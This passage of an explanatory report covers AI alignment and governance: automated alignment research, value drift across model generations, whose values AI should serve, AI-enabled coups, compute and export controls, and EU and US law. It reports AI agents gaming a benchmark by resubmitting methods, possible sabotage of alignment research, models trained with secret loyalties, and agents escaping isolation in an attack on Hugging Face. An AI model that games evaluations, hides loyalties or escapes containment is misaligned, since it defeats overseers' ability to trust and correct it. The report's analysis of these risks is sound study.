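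For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents covered 85% of the distance and the humans 20%.

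Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human volunteers could not test and improve their ideas. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general ability, but a few trial runs might have fixed that. The volunteers also may not have been the strongest researchers. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was.

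The study is good evidence that AI can fix faults people already know how to measure. Readers could easily take an earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, to mean that it covers more. The agents cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. That count is a minimum because a Claude model did the final checking and could have missed some cases.

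In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic had released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet had used the same audit to choose its best attempt.

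Many of the hardest problems have no such audit. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), describe three ways automated research could fail: the AI might sabotage it, it might visibly fail to find a solution, or it might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. They worry most about the third, which could lead a developer to confidently build a misaligned successor. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies planning to automate alignment research are admitting they can't solve the problem themselves.

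### Fifty generations

Suppose each AI system trains its successor, and 99% of the intended aims survive each time. After 50 generations, about 61% of the original aims remain (0.99⁵⁰). If 99.9% survive each time, about 95% remain.

Correction between generations can help a lot, depending on what the inspectors compare each system with. If they look only at what changed in the latest generation and repair a tenth of it, the loss per generation falls from 1% to 0.9%, and 64% of the original aims remain after 50 generations. If they compare each system with the original aims and repair a tenth of everything lost so far, the total loss levels off at about 8%, so 92% remain however many generations follow. People would therefore need to keep a record of their original aims and have an inspector who could still understand it. An AI inspector from the previous generation might also have drifted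 from those aims.

Suppose alignment drifts by 1% in each generation, and inspectors miss a fifth of that drift. Even if they immediately fix everything they notice, 0.2% goes uncorrected each time, and about 90% of the original alignment remains at the end.

A percentage can't capture how well a system's aims are preserved, because some losses matter more than others. A system that stopped accepting correction could end the process of each model helping to align the next, which is far more serious than a system no longer caring about spelling. The error rate could also rise as systems get harder to supervise, or fall as AI researchers find better methods. A new model is less capable than its predecessor for much of its training, which gives the predecessor a chance to catch problems early.

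Failure might also be all or nothing. If each generation has a 1% chance of producing a system with entirely the wrong aims, the chance that all 50 generations go well is 61%. Correction would then help only if somebody noticed the failure while they could still retrain the system or switch it off.

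## Who decides what counts as a beneficial outcome?

Even if developers could preserve a system's aims perfectly through fifty generations, somebody would still have to choose those aims. A system that does exactly what its operator wants serves a bad operator as well as a good one. If a secret police force used it to read every message in the country and list the dissidents, the system would still be perfectly aligned with its operator.

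Ordinary requests can lead to harm too. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. A model that follows this rule does what both the user and OpenAI want, but if the plan succeeds, more people will smoke.

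People also disagree about which outcomes are beneficial. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts human survival first and wants strict international limits on AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants growth and abundance, and considers regulation an obstacle to both. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and wants those communities to be free to refuse it. Andreessen would celebrate a policy that doubled the speed of AI development, even if he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would consider it a disaster, agreed on what difference the policy would make.

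Many Americans share some hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to it. But a government couldn't use these results to decide what to do if the fastest route to a cure also eliminated jobs fastest.

### Four things to align a system with

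The most obvious candidate is the operator, meaning whoever gives the system its instructions. OpenAI uses a modified version of this. Its models are meant to follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. It argues that if they obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The main objection to aligning AI with operators is that other people bear many of the consequences. For example, OpenAI's fixed rules forbid helping someone build a bomb, but they don't rule out helping a tobacco company.

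A developer could instead align a system with the law or a written constitution, which limits what an operator can order. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models. But laws can be unjust, as apartheid laws were in South Africa for decades. Somebody also has to write the rules, and whoever can rewrite them has the final say. Anthropic can amend Claude's constitution without asking anyone outside the company, and outsiders may struggle to understand what it requires. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought the document was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suited them better.

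Developers could also ask people what they want and combine the answers, but there may be no consistent way to combine them. Suppose a chatbot can respond to political questions by refusing, by giving both sides, or by giving an opinion. Three equally large groups rank these options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Both sides | Opinion |
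| B | Both sides | Opinion | Refuse |
| C | Opinion | Refuse | Both sides |

Two thirds of people prefer refusing over giving both sides, two thirds prefer giving both sides over giving an opinion, and two thirds prefer giving an opinion over refusing. Whichever option wins, most people prefer one of the others. If people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

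Finally, a system could aim at what people would want after careful reflection. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would predict these wishes and act on them where they agree. This would avoid locking in today's mistakes. For example, a system that followed the stated preferences of European voters in 1750 might have protected the slave trade, which many of them could have rejected if they had known more and thought harder.

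However, nobody could independently check the prediction. If a system predicted that humanity, on reflection, would want to stop having children, we could not tell whether it had discovered something important about us or made a mistake. People might also reach different conclusions depending on what they learned first, in which case there would be no single answer to predict.

### Asking the public

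In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and had at least heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

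To protect minorities, the researchers selected statements by their support across groups rather than their overall popularity. Software sorted the participants into two groups by similarity of opinion, and the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. For example, if one group contains 80% of the participants, a statement supported by 99% of that group and 20% of the other has 83% support overall but scores only 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.2. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% support in each group if both liked it equally. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

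They then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias than the company's on nine social dimensions and did about as well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution, so these results don't establish that the public's model behaved as the public wanted. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with the company's constitution in some areas and had different preferences in others.

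The models Anthropic released in March 2024 had one new principle from the experiment, according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family*. The principle was that the models should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic says it reduced stereotyping. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023, so the public's influence was small.

In a larger international exercise, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

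The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Spec itself. Participants never read it, and the model that applied it had learned from earlier data on human preferences, so its agreement with them may have come from that data rather than the Spec. OpenAI also didn't check with participants whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes and rejected or postponed others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content. It also reports that many participants wanted models to write erotica for adults and political messages tailored to individuals, but OpenAI adopted neither change.

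*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), collected about 15,000 of the participants' own criteria for good answers to 986 requests. It also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per request. When 982 people ranked new answers to some of the requests, they preferred whichever of two answers scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order.

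The shorter version left out much of the disagreement. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version included neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

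It is unclear whether OpenAI's work has changed any deployed model. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, including feedback from deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. But it also said its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a change to the Spec doesn't prove that a model behaves differently. Anthropic has begun conversations with religious and other groups, which it hopes might inform Claude's constitution.

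In all these projects, the company chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers. It could give the public real power by promising in advance to adopt any rule that got enough votes. That would be risky if people judged the AI's responses one at a time. A participant might reasonably like a political message written just for them without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. A binding process would therefore need to give people time to hear evidence and weigh such effects, as jurors do.

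### How much is at stake besides survival

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series for the research organisation Forethought, that avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task. People could survive and still end up with a future far worse than the best they could have had.

A simple calculation illustrates their case. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would have 10% of the value of the best possible one. If extinction has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving full value without making survival more likely would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as large.

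The 10% is low because MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single flaw can cost a future most of its value. A rich and peaceful civilisation might mistreat animals on an enormous scale, or build conscious digital minds and enslave them. If the value of the future is the product of several such factors, moderate mistakes in each can also greatly reduce it. With ten factors, each at 80% of its best level, the total is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best possible value.

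The result depends heavily on what counts as full value. Someone who would be satisfied with a world of healthy, free and prosperous people might put the expected future at 90% of full value if humanity survives. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value would then be 0.72. Making survival certain would add 0.18, while raising the future to full value would add only 0.08, so preventing extinction would matter more. People disagree about ethics, and they can't determine by measurement which scale is right.

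Multiplying also treats a guaranteed 10% of the possible value as equal to a 10% chance of all of it and a 90% chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble on behalf of everyone alive. Extinction would kill billions of people who never agreed to risk their lives for a higher expected value, which is a reason to prevent it whatever the value of the distant future.

The calculation compares the size of two problems but not how hard it is to make progress on each. In the original example, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001, and one more percentage point of value adds 0.008. Work on survival would be the better choice if the same effort gained more than eight times as many points of survival as of value. That is possible, because people have a much clearer idea of how to prevent a pandemic than of how to make a civilisation morally better. Still, the essays identify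 a real gap in plans that aim only for survival.

### Power in fewer hands

Most of a good future could be lost if a small group seized control of it. Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days.

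In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only the head of state. A company executive could give systems a secret loyalty during training that would remain after the army bought them. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. Better alignment with operators would make all of this easier, because the systems would follow orders more reliably.

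Developers can train systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Claude's constitution requires this refusal even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such training could stop a customer, but the people who control training could train a different model without that rule. Outside auditors who suspected that a model had a secret loyalty might find it, as three teams found the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment.

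Sceptics point out that several companies have models of similar quality, so none has a monopoly on advanced AI, and that armies still consist mostly of people. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could use AI to stage a coup today. They are less reassuring about a president who already commands the army and can order several companies to cooperate. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in November that a human must be involved in major military operations, but this rule would not help if the human involved was leading the coup.

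### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. Like *Water Above the Ocean*, the paper warns that governments may neglect people whose work they no longer need, and it applies the same reasoning to the economy and culture. Each step toward replacing people can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that waits for human analysts makes slower decisions.

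Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate, and wages make up 60% of national income. A general strike threatens 60% of its revenue. If automation reduces wages to 10% of income, a strike threatens only 10%, and the government has more reason to listen to the owners of data centres. The owners can then lobby for laws that speed up automation, which reduces the workers' influence further. Culture could change in a similar way if AI systems wrote most of what people read, and other AI systems chose what to show them.

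*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that AI built in an economy organised around growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. The paper goes further than the evidence in claiming that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal, since rewarding a model for fixing software doesn't teach it to maximise GDP. But thousands of systems that obey their operators could still have the same effect as systems trained to pursue growth, if nearly all those operators wanted higher profits. The paper proposes governing AI as a commons and favouring human-controlled tools over autonomous agents.

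One reply is that people have political power for reasons other than their work. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of influence in most democracies. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and remained a democracy, although oil money has helped rulers elsewhere ignore their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. These examples suggest that people can keep their rights after a government stops depending on their work, at least if they secure those rights beforehand.

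Another reply is that aligned AI would help people notice the problem and organise against it. If everyone had a capable assistant that was on their side, they could follow politics more closely. Kulveit and colleagues worry that knowing about a problem may not be enough when any country that limits automation falls behind its rivals. A state could also restrict or redirect the assistants once it no longer depended on the people using them.

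### Keeping choices open

Since nobody knows which goal is right, people could postpone the decision and try to avoid lock-in, where an outcome becomes very hard to reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe, would spend a long time thinking about its future before doing anything irreversible.

Waiting to commit to a goal is worthwhile only if people are likely to learn something and to keep control in the meantime. Suppose a government is 60% sure that it has found the right goal, and would be 90% sure after twenty years of debate. During those years, someone else might permanently impose a bad goal, with probability q. If wrong goals are worth nothing, committing now gives a 60% chance of success and waiting gives 0.9 × (1 − q), so waiting is better if q is below one third.

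To keep q low, governments would have to stop any one group from gaining permanent control, and developers would have to build systems that accept correction and can be switched off. People would also need an income and a vote that didn't depend on the owners of AI. The rules for AI systems would have to be amendable, preferably with deadlines for review.

Postponing a decision can hurt people who can't wait. A patient with cancer may not live through twenty years of debate, so it makes sense to delay only decisions that are hard to undo. A hospital can try an AI system that designs drugs and stop using it if it works badly, but a country that gives AI control of its army may not be able to take it back.

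Keeping most choices open requires ruling out a few. Germany's 1949 constitution lets parliament change most articles by a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The drafters had seen the Nazis use legal powers to end elections, and they decided that later generations should be free to change almost anything, but not to give up the power to make further changes.

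## Which laws and institutions could guide AI, and what have they changed?

Rules about AI, like rules that forbid later generations to abolish democracy, work only if judges and officials enforce them. Enforcing them is hard because governments get most of their information about AI from the companies they regulate. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the EU had learned of some AI incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

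Governments can intervene at five points, and need different information at each.

| Where the rule applies | How it works | What the regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Licences for selling or renting out chips | Who has the chips and who uses them |
| Training | Duties that begin when a training run passes a set size | How much compute each run uses |
| Testing before release | Required tests, sometimes by outsiders | What the model can do without its safeguards |
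| Release and use | Limits on access, bans on some products, incident reports | Who uses the model and what goes wrong |
| After harm | Damages and fines | Which system caused the harm and which precautions its developer skipped |

### Why compute is easier to govern than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is the AI input that governments can control most easily. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, while a chip can be in only one place at a time. Some of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI.

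They name four useful properties of compute. First, governments can detect it. A hundred thousand chips that each draw a kilowatt use as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, even before cooling. A government can find a data centre that large but may not be able to tell what the chips are doing. Second, a supplier can exclude a customer by refusing to deliver chips.

Compute is also easy to quantify. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a company would need about 29,000 of them to reach the threshold in 100 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, can estimate the largest model it could have trained.

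Finally, very few companies make these chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use these properties. Governments could keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, or give more compute to beneficial projects. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate with one another, which would make it hard to combine them into large clusters. They could also build chips that run a risky training job only if several parties approve it. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

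Better algorithms gradually weaken all such controls. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, and the price of computing halves every two years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $5.6 million in two years. If training it takes 10²⁶ operations now, it would take about 10²⁵ by then, far below California's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many more companies and universities.

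The largest developers can use the better algorithms too, so they will probably still reach new capabilities first. Compute controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, which gives others time to prepare. They are much less effective against dangerous specialised models that need little compute, such as some used in biology. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing.

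### The test case: US chip exports

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Washington tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024.

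In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, had worked from a presumption that it would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption, and the bureau now considers each application separately. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample.

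By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). One approved buyer was New Matrix. New York Times reporters found its offices empty, and two analysts suspected it was a front for companies tied to a restricted investment firm, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

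US approval didn't guarantee that H200 chips would reach China, which restricts their import to encourage its companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but didn't explain why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

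The latest rule, in force since 19 November, covers the remote rental of chips. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

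The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to say export law didn't cover the service of renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. The bureau also may not enforce the rule enthusiastically. Its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

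Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December its leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. One would give Congress more say over export rules, and another would press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. The third, the Chip Security Act, would fill a large gap by requiring manufacturers to track where their chips are. Export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has been moved to another country, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

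### Have the export controls worked?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, and including it would raise China's share to roughly 8%. Smuggling continues, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has traced restricted chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

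Export controls very probably reduced China's compute by a lot, even though Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway because they have less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But sellers applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked buyers, while Epoch's estimates imply China had only about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed.

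The controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have had a clearer effect than those on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the equipment controls significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Limits on chips haven't kept Chinese developers from building competitive models, though their models trail American ones by several months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers like DeepSeek adapted by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. That is true, but better-equipped rivals can copy most of these methods, so efficiency alone doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

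Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on how fast AI improves. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that progress had reached a plateau, and that strict controls could needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Progress since then has made a plateau seem unlikely. However, the controls were designed to preserve an American lead, and having fewer chips doesn't in itself make a Chinese model safer. The controls could improve safety indirectly if American developers used their lead to be more careful.

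### The law on training, testing and release

The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

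The Commission has mostly used these powers to request information. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, which of them had affected Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission had announced no fine and taken no model off the market. Uuk also describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, which urged EU leaders to go further. The letter complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU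 can't yet verify.

The EU's law is also weak before a model is released. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the AI Act doesn't apply to models in testing, but would apply to one that escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission gains authority over an unreleased model only once something has gone wrong. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

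Rules about particular uses are further behind. The EU has postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the duties will start in August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. But an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

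In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating on AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which fills a gap in the EU's rules. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has added a requirement for audits, which could show whether a company follows its framework.

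Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee for oversight. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

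### Liability after harm

Liability lets a government influence developers without deciding in advance which precautions they should take. Suppose a precaution costs $7 million and would remove a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. It would prevent $10 million of damage on average, so a developer that expects to pay for all the damage will take it. But if victims can prove what caused their losses only half the time, the precaution saves the developer just $5 million on average, and the developer will skip it. Liability also deters poorly when an accident could do far more damage than the company is worth.

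A revised EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. Courts can presume that the software was defective or that it caused the harm when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. American courts are still working out how older law applies. Lawsuits can change how companies behave before any verdict. In October 2025 Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. It was facing lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had killed themselves, and cited questions from regulators.

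### Have developers changed what they do?

These laws have clearly led developers to publish frameworks and risk reports and to answer questions from EU regulators. These documents can improve decisions if writing them requires someone at the company to investigate a risk, or if outsiders can use them to catch a broken promise. But a company can also just describe what it already planned to do.

Safety frameworks are especially easy to change because each company writes its own. California can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause without breaking the law.

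Even a fixed framework can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Outside assessors have generally rated developers' safety practices poorly. In December 2025 a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies and gave none higher than a C+, though the institute campaigns for stricter rules and most of the grades depended on what companies chose to disclose.

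Governments have clearly altered a decision in fewer cases. Besides the smaller launch of GPT-5.6, the best example comes from export law. In 2026 a federal letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't identify its foreign users at short notice, especially those working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The case shows that a government can stop the use of a frontier model very quickly, but also that such an order can affect people it wasn't aimed at. Americans lost access too, presumably including some who were using the models to repair software.

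A bill can also have an effect before it becomes law. While Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress contributed to the decision, although Nvidia's chief executive was also under scrutiny over his ties to a suspected Chinese spy.

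It is harder to tell why OpenAI decided to pause some of its training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. No regulator is known to have ordered either. OpenAI may have acted partly out of fear of fines, but it may also have feared another attack or losing customers.

Comparing companies that a law covers with companies that it doesn't can help isolate the law's effect. Suppose covered companies lengthen their safety tests from four weeks to seven after a law takes effect, while other companies go from three weeks to five. The law probably added about one week, because covered companies would have added the other two anyway. This estimate would be rough because there are few frontier developers and small companies copy large ones. Internal records would be better evidence. If an auditor found that a company had scheduled a launch for May, failed a required test and moved the launch to July, the test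 almost certainly contributed to the delay.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments have more time to work out how to govern AI well than many people fear. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that people used it during only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

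If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments can correct mistakes as they appear and should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a model asked to write an email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies. They argue that this would concentrate power, expose everyone to the same flaws, and reduce the number of people who could study the models and build defences.

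Supporters of an international ban on superintelligence reply that ordinary policy will be too slow. Peter Barnett makes a version of this argument when he warns about a point of no return. If AI can cause irreversible harm soon after it becomes capable enough, governments can't rely on learning from smaller accidents first.

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence from 2026 against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It happened during testing, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. The Commission then took almost four months to send OpenAI detailed questions about incidents, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which also suggests that regulators have less time than they did with electricity, at least for systems that developers use themselves.

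Other evidence favours resilience, such as Mozilla's progress in hardening Firefox with Claude models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through gaps in their isolation, the kind of problem ordinary security engineering is supposed to fix. The order that led Anthropic to disable its models is a small example of the harm a drastic intervention can do.

The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different dangers. Ordinary policy has a reasonable chance of keeping up with harms that spread as customers use a model, such as fraud, because regulators can see them and companies can correct them. It is much less suited to a model that causes serious harm before release. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whichever side is right, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. To help with harm before release, those policies would have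 to cover unreleased models, as California's reports on internal use already do.

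## Can the pace of frontier AI be set deliberately?

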